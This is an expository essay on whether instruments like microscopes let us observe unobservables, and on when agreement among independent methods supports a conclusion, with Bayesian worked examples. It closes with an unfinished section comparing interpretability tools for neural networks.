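Gava (2014) objected in *Do Constructive Empiricists See Paramecia Too?* that van Fraassen's position is circular. Microscope users can follow a paramecium as it swims, view it from several angles and check it with other instruments. If van Fraassen says that none of this counts as empirical investigation because it uses instruments, he has assumed his conclusion.

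The paramecium was a poor example in any case, because a person with good eyesight should be able to see one as a pale moving speck against a dark background, which would make it observable by van Fraassen's own definition. Gava says that nobody can see it without a microscope, but gives its average size as about 0.25 millimetres. That is twice the width of the squares on a common platelet grid, which good eyes can just make out. One can watch the speck cross a drop of water and check that its image crosses the field the opposite way, as it should in a microscope that inverts the image. Van Fraassen allowed this kind of check for the tree. It works for the organism's position and direction, but not for its hairs, which are about a thousand times thinner than the organism is long.

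Gava concluded that a constructive empiricist can move the line between observable and unobservable things and keep the rest of the view, as Hacking and van Fraassen had already allowed.

### Frog eggs and the legs of a mite

Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic About Them?*, tried to settle the bracketed question of whether microscope images are copies of something real, in the case of cells. A frog's egg is a single cell 1 to 6 millimetres across, and anyone can watch it divide without a microscope. Its cells keep dividing until they are too small to see. Under a microscope, these small cells look much like the ones visible without it. Larraín argued that since the images of the large cells are copies of something real, the images of the small ones are too.

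This resembles the series of shrinking grids that Magnus used, except that the cells become smaller on their own, by dividing. In a simple model, an egg 1 millimetre wide splits into equal spheres without growing, and each division shrinks the diameter by a factor of about 1.26. After only 12 divisions there are 4,096 cells, each about 0.06 millimetres wide, which is just below the limit of good eyesight, and the way they divide doesn't change at that size.

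Larraín's argument assumes that if one thing is similar to a second and the second to a third, the first is similar to the third. That rule is unreliable, because small differences can add up along a series. The observed process of division is better support, since people can see where the small cells came from. The argument also covers only whole cells, so Larraín relied on Hacking's argument from coincidence for their contents. Certain drugs greatly increase the number of peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats, in electron micrographs. When biochemists break open the treated cells and separate the pieces in a centrifuge, they also find more of the peroxisomes' characteristic enzyme.

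Larraín also retold an objection that Chihara and Chihara published in 1993. The mite *Histiostoma laboratorium* is barely visible, and its legs can be seen only under a microscope. If someone removes the legs under the microscope, the mite stops walking. This is a stronger case of interference than Hacking's microinjection, because anybody can see the result with the naked eye. An agnostic can still say that a certain procedure with a needle regularly leaves mites unable to move, but can't give the obvious explanation that the mites have lost their legs.

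### Experience without the senses

John Norton would drop the question of whether anybody sees through a microscope. In *Experience Generalized* (2025), he argues that experience has authority because a continuous physical process connects us with the thing we want to know about. Human eyes and noses were once the best means of making that connection, but often they no longer are. As a teenager, Norton identified gases by smell. Later, as an oil refinery engineer, he had to be sure that no hydrogen remained in a vessel before anyone let oxygen in. Hydrogen has no smell, so he took samples to a laboratory, where an instrument separated and measured the gases.

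Norton thinks Hacking chose the wrong standard when he compared microscopes with ordinary sight, which is full of illusions. An instrument does not have to produce a picture. One early type of radar screen showed only a blip whose height gave an object's distance. In ptychography, a microscope records many overlapping views that look like useless blurs, and a computer calculates a clear image from them.

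This describes how scientists learn things better than an account that stops at the senses. But a continuous connection is not enough. An unbroken physical process connected fixed bacteria to the micrographs of mesosomes, and it carried accurate information about dead, damaged cells. Norton also requires that the process reflect the thing faithfully and that we can tell the thing's real properties from artifacts. Microscopists still have to meet those conditions case by case, however they define experience.

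Finnur Dellsén raises a related difficulty in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), arguing that constructive empiricism cannot make sense of scientists' constant effort to extend what they can observe. *Expanding the Empirical Realm: No Threat to Constructive Empiricism* defends van Fraassen against this charge. The engine view seems to partly answer it, since each new instrument produces additional visible effects against which to test theories.

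### Perrin's thirteen routes to one number

Van Fraassen's fullest answer to what an agnostic should make of two instruments that agree concerns the French physicist Jean Perrin. Around 1908, Perrin measured Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. According to Mayo (1986), *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, he collected estimates from 13 different phenomena, and they clustered around 7 × 10²³. The modern value is about 6.0 × 10²³.

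One of them was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Albert Einstein had worked out how far such a grain should wander if molecules are knocking it about. For a grain of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η at absolute temperature T, the average squared displacement in one direction after time t is

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant. With the modern value of N, a grain of radius half a micrometre in water at room temperature typically moves about 5 micrometres in 30 seconds. If N were ten times larger, it would move about 1.6 micrometres. Measuring the movement therefore gives N.

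Radium provides another route. The alpha particles it emits become helium atoms, so N is the number of particles counted, n, divided by the number of standard amounts of helium collected, h. If both methods are right, then

n / h = RTt / (3πηa⟨x²⟩).

N has dropped out, leaving an equation between measurable quantities. Perrin made this point in general terms at the end of his account, saying that in such an equation "only evident realities enter".

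Realists usually read the agreement among Perrin's results as proof that molecules exist, and the speech at his 1926 Nobel Prize ceremony credited him with having "put a definite end to the long struggle" over the question. Nancy Cartwright's version of the argument, which Mayo examines, is close to Hacking's argument about dots. Cartwright argues that although Perrin was unsure of some of the models behind his calculations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all his results to agree if they were artifacts.

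Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, gives a different account of what Perrin achieved. He starts from two demands that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made of any physical theory: each quantity in the theory must be calculable from measurements, and different ways of calculating it must give the same value. The calculation may use the theory itself, provided that the measurements could have conflicted with the theory. Suppose a theory says that pressure times volume equals an unknown constant times temperature. If the pressure is 2, the volume 3 and the temperature 30, the constant is 0.2. A second set of readings, 3, 1 and 15, gives 0.2 again. If the last temperature had been 11, the constant would have been about 0.27 and the theory would have failed.

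On this reading, nineteenth-century atomic theory was in trouble because it contained quantities that nobody could measure, or that gave conflicting results when measured. John Dalton's theory of 1808 linked combining proportions, the structure of molecules and relative atomic weights, and chemists could measure only the first. When Jean-Baptiste Dumas's measurements of vapour densities gave inconsistent atomic weights, he said that he would like to "erase the word 'atom' from science". In the sentence before, he said that the things chemists called atoms were really groups of molecules, though philosophers often quote the remark as a refusal to believe in invisible things. Perrin made the remaining quantities measurable, and the results agreed.

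This explains well why scientists cared so much about conflicting values, but less well why former opponents of atoms announced that they now believed in them. Van Fraassen replies that scientists seldom distinguish between saying that a theory is true and saying that it points physics in a good direction. He also notes that Perrin assumed throughout that molecules exist, and that Perrin's version of the theory, which used hard elastic spheres, already faced problems.

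Mayo, who is not defending agnosticism, doubts for another reason that the agreement proved the existence of molecules. In her view, it showed that the results were no accident, but not what caused them. If a halo appears round someone's head in photographs from many cameras, the cameras are probably not at fault, but a mirror or a stained-glass window might be causing it. She thinks Perrin identified the cause by a more specific test. Currents in the liquid would push neighbouring grains the same way, whereas molecular collisions should move each grain independently, and its displacements should follow the bell-shaped pattern of random errors. Perrin checked 500 displacements against that pattern.

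Someone who takes van Fraassen's view can treat agreement between microscopes the same way as agreement about N. The agnostic can use the position of a dot in an electron micrograph to predict where a fluorescent dye will glow, and the prediction could fail. Mesosomes failed a similar test when microbiologists left out the fixative. The value of such a test depends on how independent the methods are. Each of Perrin's 13 methods used some part of the atomic theory to turn a measurement into a value of N, so they were not fully independent.

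## What it takes for two methods to be independent (1981–2026)

Perrin's 13 methods all drew on atomic theory, yet few people think their agreement was worthless. So two methods can have something in common and still be independent in the sense that an argument from coincidence requires. Philosophers who have tried to define this independence often cite William Wimsatt's 1981 essay *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, in which he recommended using several independent methods to find out whether a result is an artifact of one of them.

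In the nineteenth century William Whewell had already called this idea the consilience of inductions. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure the same property by several methods, and Wimsatt's essay appeared in a book in Campbell's honour. Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) traced the word "robust" to the statistician George Box, who in 1953 applied it to analyses whose conclusions survive changes in their assumptions. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins defended comparing simplified models by saying that "truth is the intersection of independent lies".

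Levins' remark depends on the word "independent". If several people agree beforehand to tell the same lie, their stories will have that lie in common. Wimsatt called agreement among methods that look independent but are not *pseudorobustness*.

### Two kinds of independence

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) distinguishes two senses of "independent" in arguments from robustness. One is *ontic independence*, which methods have if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking had this sense in mind when he called the processes in different microscopes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", and so did Culp when she asked for techniques that rest on different theories.

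Two results are *probabilistically independent* if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one of them tells us nothing about the other. For example, someone who has not heard the score of a baseball game can use a radio report of it to guess what the newspaper will print, but someone who already knows the score learns nothing more about the newspaper report from the radio, unless one copied the other.

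Write H for the hypothesis, E₁ and E₂ for the two results, and P(E₁ | H) for the probability of E₁ if H is true. Stegenga and Menon's full definition has four conditions:

1. E₁ alone supports H: P(H | E₁) > P(H).
2. E₂ alone supports H: P(H | E₂) > P(H).
3. The results are independent if H is true: P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H).
4. The results are independent if H is false: P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H).

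When all four conditions hold, the two results together support H more than either does alone. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The ratio is above 1 for any result that supports H, and multiplying the odds on H by it gives the new odds. Conditions 3 and 4 make the ratio for both results equal to the product of the two separate ratios, which is larger than either because both are above 1.

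A light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent regardless of what they are used for, but whether their results are probabilistically independent depends on the question. The results may be independent evidence about the instrument but not about the living cell, as with the mesosomes.

### When different methods are not enough

Robustness fails in a familiar way when the methods share a step. Mesosomes are one example, and Stegenga and Menon give another in which the conclusion turned out to be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones is DNA. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight, how it absorbed ultraviolet light and how it moved in an electric field. Enzymes that break down protein left it active,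 but an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.

Critics replied that the purified substance might contain a little protein, which the chemical tests of the time could miss at levels up to 5 per cent, and that this protein might be causing the effect. All six tests used the same purified material, so the same contamination could have affected all six results. Avery was right about DNA, but a reader in 1944 had good reason to treat his results as much weaker evidence than six independent results would have been.

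Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rest on entirely separate background theories. Sharing a theory is a problem mainly when the theory is doubtful. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, for example, but an error in wave optics is so unlikely to explain why their results match that we can ignore it.

Their more surprising claim is that ontically independent evidence can fail even when no step is shared. They imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. The tests for hair and blood have no important assumptions in common, and the detective knows how common each trait is among the suspects:

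| Trait | Suspects from La Jolla | Suspects from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

The hair alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6, and so does the blood alone. But the two together lower it:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33.

If hair and blood type had been independent within each group, 36 per cent of the La Jolla suspects and 16 per cent of the others would have had both traits, and the probability would have risen to 0.69. But few of the La Jolla suspects have both. Stegenga and Menon suggest this could be because a gang picks its members by hair colour and blood type.

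One could reply that the two pieces of evidence were never independent, because something links hair to blood among these suspects. Stegenga and Menon answer that ontic independence would then depend on the details of each case and the hypothesis in question, which brings it close to probabilistic independence. The case is contrived, as they admit, but something similar could happen in a laboratory. If two dyes competed for the same sites in a real structure, the structure would rarely take up both, and a spot that did would more likely be a clump of debris that absorbs anything.

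### A worked example

Shared errors are a more common problem than traits that exclude each other, and a simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that, before any test, a structure has a probability of 0.2 of being real. Each of two methods shows it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. After one positive result, the probability that it is real is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

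If the methods' errors are independent, they both show a real structure with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unreal one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After two positive results the probability is

(0.2 × 0.81) / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 0.162 / 0.234 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that when the structure is not real, a shared cause, such as a fixative, makes both methods show it 20 per cent of the time. We keep each method's overall rate of false positives at 0.3. In the other 80 per cent of cases each method must then err by itself with some probability q, where

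0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3, and hence q = 0.125.

The probability that both methods err together is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2125,

which is more than twice the 0.09 that independence gives. Two positive results now yield only

0.162 / (0.162 + 0.8 × 0.2125) = 0.162 / 0.332 ≈ 0.49.

The second positive result therefore adds 6 percentage points instead of 26. Testing each method separately would give the same rates, 0.9 and 0.3, with or without the shared cause. Detecting the shared cause would require checking how often the methods go wrong on the same specimens.

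Adding more methods with the same weakness lowers the probability that the structure is real. With independent errors, three positive results bring the probability to 0.87 and four bring it to 0.95. With the shared cause, three bring it to 0.47 and ten to 0.30, which is lower than after one positive result. Each method misses a real structure one time in ten, so ten methods would usually include at least one miss, whereas the shared cause, when present, always makes every method give a positive result. This assumes that the methods miss real structures independently. If they always detect or miss a real structure together, the probability levels off at about 0.53 however many methods agree.

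Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, gives a general formula that covers both the murder and the microscope. It uses a similarity term, S, which is the probability of getting both results divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. S takes one value if the hypothesis is true and another if it is false, and

joint likelihood ratio = (ratio for E₁) × (ratio for E₂) × S(if true) / S(if false).

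In the shared-cause example, each ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. S is 1 if the structure is real and 0.2125 / 0.09 ≈ 2.36 if it is not, so the joint ratio is about 3.8 instead of 9. In the detective example, each ratio is 1.5, but S is about 0.56 for La Jolla and 2.5 for elsewhere. The joint ratio is therefore 0.5, which counts against the hypothesis because it is below 1.

Dethier concludes that agreement among computer models can support a hypothesis in the same way as agreement among experiments, because the formula contains only probabilities, regardless of their source. He is right about the formula, but a microscopist can't get the values of S from it. Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can often know these values.

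### Different likely errors

Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, are more optimistic. They distinguish inferring a phenomenon from data from inferring a theory from phenomena. A microscopist makes the first kind of inference when she concludes from dark spots on a photograph that a cell contains granules. Triangulation, their word for robustness across methods of detection, belongs to this first kind, which concerns the physical processes that produced the data. Experimenters can investigate how those processes go wrong without knowing every assumption behind them.

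On this account, two methods are independent if they do not share systematic errors and biases. Independence therefore comes in degrees and depends on what the methods are supposed to detect. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows the oxygen in blood, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the tiny currents that nerve cells produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a certain area of the brain is active, but not as evidence about what that area does, because researchers using them for that purpose make the same assumptions about which mental functions belong to which areas.

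Researchers can also test a method's reliability by experiment. Neuroscientists long distrusted fMRI because they did not fully understand the physics of its signal. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, an experiment convinced them, in which researchers electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and the fMRI images changed accordingly. The experiment was a case of interfering in Hacking's sense.

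Their main case is a dispute about whether people care about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often give up money by refusing unfair offers. Some economists think this shows a concern for fairness, while others suspect that the players are misapplying everyday habits or trying to play an odd game "correctly". Brain scans of people playing the game look like a second, independent method.

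But some other feature of the laboratory could upset the players and cause both their refusals and the emotional activity in the scans. Scanning people during the same game is like putting the same fixed cells in a second microscope. Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest changing the emotional response directly, as some experimenters have done by giving players a benzodiazepine (a sedative) or the hormone oxytocin. Asking players why they refused would also help, since such reports probably have different errors.

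The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued in 2015 that results are rarely, if ever, fully independent when the hypothesis is false, because something else must then have caused the first result and might cause the second too. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that only plausible common causes matter. Scientists do every experiment in air that contains oxygen, but nobody treats oxygen as a likely source of error in all of them. The example supports their reply, because if the shared cause operates 1 per cent of the time instead of 20, two positive results give 0.68, almost the same as with perfect independence.

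### Ruling out rivals

Schupbach (2018) replaces independence with elimination. On his account, a set of methods is diverse to the extent that we can order them so that each new detection is evidence against a rival explanation that earlier detections did not rule out. Harris sets out this account and criticises part of it in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025).

Schupbach's example is Brownian motion, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen in 1827. The explanations that later competed with molecular collisions included currents, evaporation and a sexual drive in the pollen. Seeing the motion in another kind of pollen would not have been evidence against the sexual drive, but seeing it in inorganic grains was, because molecules should move those too and a sexual drive should not.

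Schupbach made this precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a result E:

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when H makes E much less surprising. His conditions for a useful new detection start with H and a rival that compete with each other and both explain the results so far. H must strongly explain why the new method would detect the result, and the rival must strongly explain why it would not. If the new method then detects the result, the probability of H must go up.

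The example with the shared cause shows the value of this. After two positive results, the probability is 0.49 that the structure is real, 0.48 that the shared cause is responsible, and 0.03 that two separate errors are. The shared cause is therefore the main alternative to rule out. A third positive result from a method with the same weakness lowers the probability that the structure is real to 0.47. If the third method has the same rates of 0.9 and 0.3 but the shared cause cannot affect it, a positive result instead raises the probability from 0.49 to 0.74.

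Schupbach's account explains why unfixed cells mattered so much in the mesosome case. Two fixatives had agreed, but fixation in general could still have produced the result. The account also suggests asking, when choosing the next method, what could still produce the result if the structure were not there.

Harris grants that the account fits experimental cases like Brown's but denies that it covers a common use of computer models, in which scientists conclude that a result holds in the real world because several models with incompatible assumptions produce it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had applied Schupbach's account to climate models. In his example, two models represent clouds differently, and both imply that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C.

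She argues that Schupbach's conditions cannot hold here. For someone who thinks that at most one of the two treatments of clouds can be adequate except by luck, the hypothesis that both models are tracking the truth has probability zero. For someone who thinks the difference between the treatments does not matter, both models were bound to give the same answer, so no rival hypothesis could have predicted a disagreement. A person who is unsure which view is right still knows that one of the two hypotheses Schupbach needs is missing.

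Agreement may support a conclusion anyway. Harris imagines a room of people who all name the same suspect, and a detective who knows that exactly one of them saw the murder. Suppose there are five people and ten equally likely suspects, and that the four who saw nothing guess at random. One person's answer raises the probability that the suspect they name is guilty from 10 to 28 per cent. If a second person gives the same name, the probability rises to 46 per cent, and if all five do, the suspect is certainly guilty. The detective only needs to suppose that the witness is probably among those who agree, not that they all know who did it.

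Harris's objection does little to weaken Schupbach's account of microscopes, because the theories of electron scattering and fluorescence are compatible, so both instruments can be right for good reasons. Aki Lehtinen raises a more relevant objection in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, forthcoming in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*. He points out that Schupbach's treatment makes the new detection almost certain if the hypothesis is true, and he thinks this is plausible only when the new method differs trivially from the old ones. A really different instrument may miss a real structure for its own reasons. But elimination does not require near-certainty. It worked with the third method in the example, which missed real structures a tenth of the time.

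### Methods that disagree

Stegenga argued in 2009 that different methods usually do not agree, and that we notice agreement more because philosophers like to study successes such as Perrin's. He distinguished inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruity, where results come in such different forms that it is unclear whether they concern the same claim. Experiments on mice and monkeys may suggest effects of different sizes, while a mathematical model predicts something that nobody measured in either animal.

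His example was how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe that it spreads only by contact, including large droplets that travel short distances. Outbreaks almost never showed the wide dispersal typical of airborne viruses, and doctors and nurses rarely caught the disease without caring closely for a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air on fine particles. They cited animal studies, mathematical models, and a case in which one passenger infected many others on an aeroplane that sat on the ground for several hours. In the 1960s, researchers had prisoners breathe the virus through filters with pores of different sizes, and the results suggested that it could be airborne.

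The answer affected whether health workers needed fitted filtration masks or cheap surgical ones. In 2007 the UK Department of Health concluded that the "balance of evidence" favoured droplets and contact, but it didn't explain how it had weighed the evidence. Stegenga thought nobody could have done much better, because scientists have no principled method for combining conflicting evidence of different kinds. He called robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, since having many methods causes the problem.

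Some of this conflict comes from treating two claims as one. The filters and the models suggest that influenza can travel through the air, and the pattern of outbreaks suggests that it mostly does not, but both may be true.

Stegenga later gave his pessimism a mathematical form. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Stegenga replaced voters with methods and candidates with hypotheses, and proved a similar theorem. Lehtinen (2013) replied in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* that evidence differs from votes, because scientists need not give an unreliable method as much weight as a reliable one, whereas every voter has an equal right to be counted.

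Lehtinen illustrated this with three methods that give scores to three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

Two methods out of three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x, so the rankings alone give no overall winner. The scores support y if the methods are equally reliable, but z if method 3 is very reliable and the others are poor. Lehtinen argues that scientists usually know something about reliability and relevance, since otherwise they could not have decided which methods to consult, and that they should use this knowledge instead of reducing everything to rankings. When they know nothing of the kind, they should not combine the results but find out more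 about the methods.

Known error rates make conflict easy to handle. Suppose that in the worked example one method shows the structure and the other does not, and that their errors are independent. A real structure gives this pair of results with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and an unreal one with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability that the structure is real falls to

(0.2 × 0.09) / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21) ≈ 0.10.

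The probability ends up below its starting value of 0.2 because these methods rarely miss a real structure, so a negative result from one of them is stronger evidence than a positive one. The influenza case is difficult because nobody could assign figures like these to a doctor's experience or a mathematical model. People can often learn the figures for a particular method, though Stegenga is right that no general rule supplies them.

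Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, drew on clinical research to answer Stegenga, defending robustness as an aim of inquiry. If investigators are working towards agreement, conflicting results are a reason to continue, not a sign that the strategy has failed. Kuorikoski and Marchionni, citing Hey, add that when we cannot compare the weight of conflicting results, we should conclude that something is wrong and suspend judgement for now. This is sound advice for research, but it does not help a health department that has to decide whether to order masks.

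### One good method or several poor ones

Robert Hudson had argued that microbiologists rejected mesosomes by judging which procedure was reliable, and in *Seeing Things* (2014) he extended the argument to science in general. Kuorikoski and Marchionni summarise it as a dilemma. If one method is reliable, we do not need the others, and if none is, adding more unreliable methods does not help. Hudson thinks that when scientists appear to argue from agreement, as Perrin did, they are really using the other methods to calibrate the one they rely on.

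The dilemma depends on every method being either reliable or useless, but the methods in the worked example fall in between. After one positive result, the structure is still probably not real, but after four from methods with independent errors, the probability that it is real is 0.95. Kuorikoski and Marchionni likewise say, without using numbers, that Hudson's claim is false if support comes in degrees and the methods are at least approximately independent.

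Hudson also objected that if independence is what matters, one could triangulate by repeating a single method, which seems absurd. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that one could, if the repetitions were independent. For example, the best way to estimate a population's average height is to measure more randomly chosen people, and adding different kinds of measurement would not help. Repetitions of a flawed preparation, however, are not independent.

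Hudson's advice to concentrate on one method still has some merit. If a microscopist cuts a method's false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.03, one positive result raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.88, about as much as positive results from three methods with the original rate and independent errors. Using a single good method also avoids the question of whether several methods share a fault. But to find out that the rate is 0.03, the microscopist needs specimens whose structure is already known, and for very small things that knowledge usually comes from another method.

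Kent Staley (2004) described a role for additional methods that falls between checking and adding support. A second result can make a claim more secure by serving as a backup in case an assumption behind the first turns out to be false. The backup works only if the same failure would not undermine both results.

### When unrelated physics is enough

For Hacking's conclusion to follow from a match between two instruments, the difference in their physics has to come with several other things:

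- **The methods differ wherever an error is likely.** Different ways of forming an image do not help if one fixative, or one person's decision about which spots to count, could have produced the result in both.
- **Anything they share is secure.** They may both rely on well-established optics, but not on a doubtful assumption.
- **Each method discriminates.** It must be more likely to show the structure if it is there than if it is not, so a stain that marks everything adds nothing.
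- **A chance match is unlikely.** Ten matching dots meet this condition, but two methods that agree on a plain "yes" can easily both be wrong.
- **A real structure would show up in both.** Otherwise agreement may count against it, as with two dyes that compete for the same sites.
- **The conclusion is no broader than the independence.** If the methods share a preparation, the conclusion covers only the instruments.

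Even when the errors of two methods are fully independent, the probability that a structure is real after two positive results depends on its initial probability. With the rates in the worked example, a structure that starts at one in a thousand is still below one in a hundred after both results. Stegenga and Menon accordingly warn that raising the probability of a hypothesis is a long way from justifying realism about it.

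## What probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses have in common (2016–2026)

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also argue from coincidence, though they seldom call it that. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), a paper on the limits of language models at arithmetic and other symbolic tasks, compares two ways of examining a model's insides, one using learned features and the other using the raw numbers. It cites the fact that both "reveal similar patterns" as support for its conclusion. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods can go wrong in the same way.

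### What there is to look at

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers that each change them. The list for one token after one layer is an *activation*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that researchers often use for this work, an activation contains 2,304 numbers.

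Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. Researchers can read every number in a network exactly, without the fixing, staining or slicing that microscope specimens often need. But the numbers come without labels, and an analysis that tries to interpret them may find patterns that play no part in how the network works. These patterns are the artifacts to worry about here.

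### Linear probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off an activation h:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b).

The probe has one weight for each number in h, and w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Adding the constant b gives z, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts to a value p between 0 and 1. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.2, then z = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.69.

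To build a probe for favourable reviews, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the network, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the favourable reviews and close to 0 for the others. Training the probe does not change the network, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers. We can picture w as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in h. The further an activation lies in the direction of the arrow, the higher its score.

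Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes two well-known weaknesses of probes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. A powerful probe may also succeed through its own learning, for instance by memorising the labels. Researchers check for this with control tasks, such as training the probe on meaningless labels to see whether it learns those too.

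### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to list the concepts in a network without anyone specifying them in advance. According to *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, SAEs are based on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store many of the things they compute as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can store more of these directions than there are numbers in an activation.

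Two numbers can hold three concepts, for example, if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives cos 120° = −0.5, and setting negative readings to 0 recovers the right answer. When two concepts are present at once, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time.

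An SAE tries to undo this packing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form, which in the notation used here is

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E) (the encoder),

ĥ = W_D f + b_D (the decoder),

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list f, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Each number in f measures how strongly one feature is active. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W_D. Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is the squared error of the rebuilt activation ĥ, and the second is the sum of the numbers in f multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer features and rebuild the activation less accurately.

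Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is active and guesses what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are good for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know, and less effective for acting on known ones.

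### Patching and attribution graphs

Circuit analysis is the search for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Its basic technique is activation patching, which Kendiukhov explains with landmarks. The researcher runs the network on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which it correctly locates in Paris, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum, but replaces the activation at one chosen place in the network with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that place helps cause the behaviour.

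Let F(h) be the output we care about, such as the probability of "Paris", and let Δ be the difference between the saved activation and the one it replaces. Then

effect of the patch = F(h + Δ) − F(h).

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.02 before the patch and 0.60 after it, the effect is 0.58. Patching thousands of places one by one is slow, so researchers often approximate the effect as Δ · ∇F(h), where ∇F(h) is how fast the output changes as each number in h changes. One backward calculation through the network gives ∇F(h) for every place at once, but the approximation is reliable only for small changes.

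Attribution graphs go further, and use learned features as their parts. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block called the MLP, which is hard to read directly. A *transcoder* is a relative of the SAE that imitates this block:

MLP(h) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where only a few of the strengths f₁, f₂, … are above 0 and d₁, d₂, … are the features' directions. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, a researcher can trace how much each feature contributes to later ones, and draw the result as a graph that ends in one number, usually the score of the next token.

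| | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Activation patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Activations with labels | Activations only | Activations from pairs of inputs, and the output | Activations, weights and transcoder features |
| Assumes | The concept is a direction | Many concepts are directions, few of them active at once | For whole activations, only that the patched state is a fair test; for parts of them, often directions too | What the SAE assumes, and that the transcoder imitates the MLP well |
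| Text | A labelled collection | A large general collection | Hand-made or generated pairs of sentences | General text for the transcoder, then one prompt |
| Who names the result | Whoever wrote the labels | A person or a language model, afterwards | The experimenter, by choosing the pair | A person or a language model, feature by feature |
| Changes the network? | No | No, unless someone edits a feature | Yes | Replaces part of it; researchers then test the graph by patching |

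### How far the tools differ

Wrong labels can spoil a probe but not the training of an SAE, which uses no labels. Patching differs from both because it shows what the network does in a state the experimenter has chosen.

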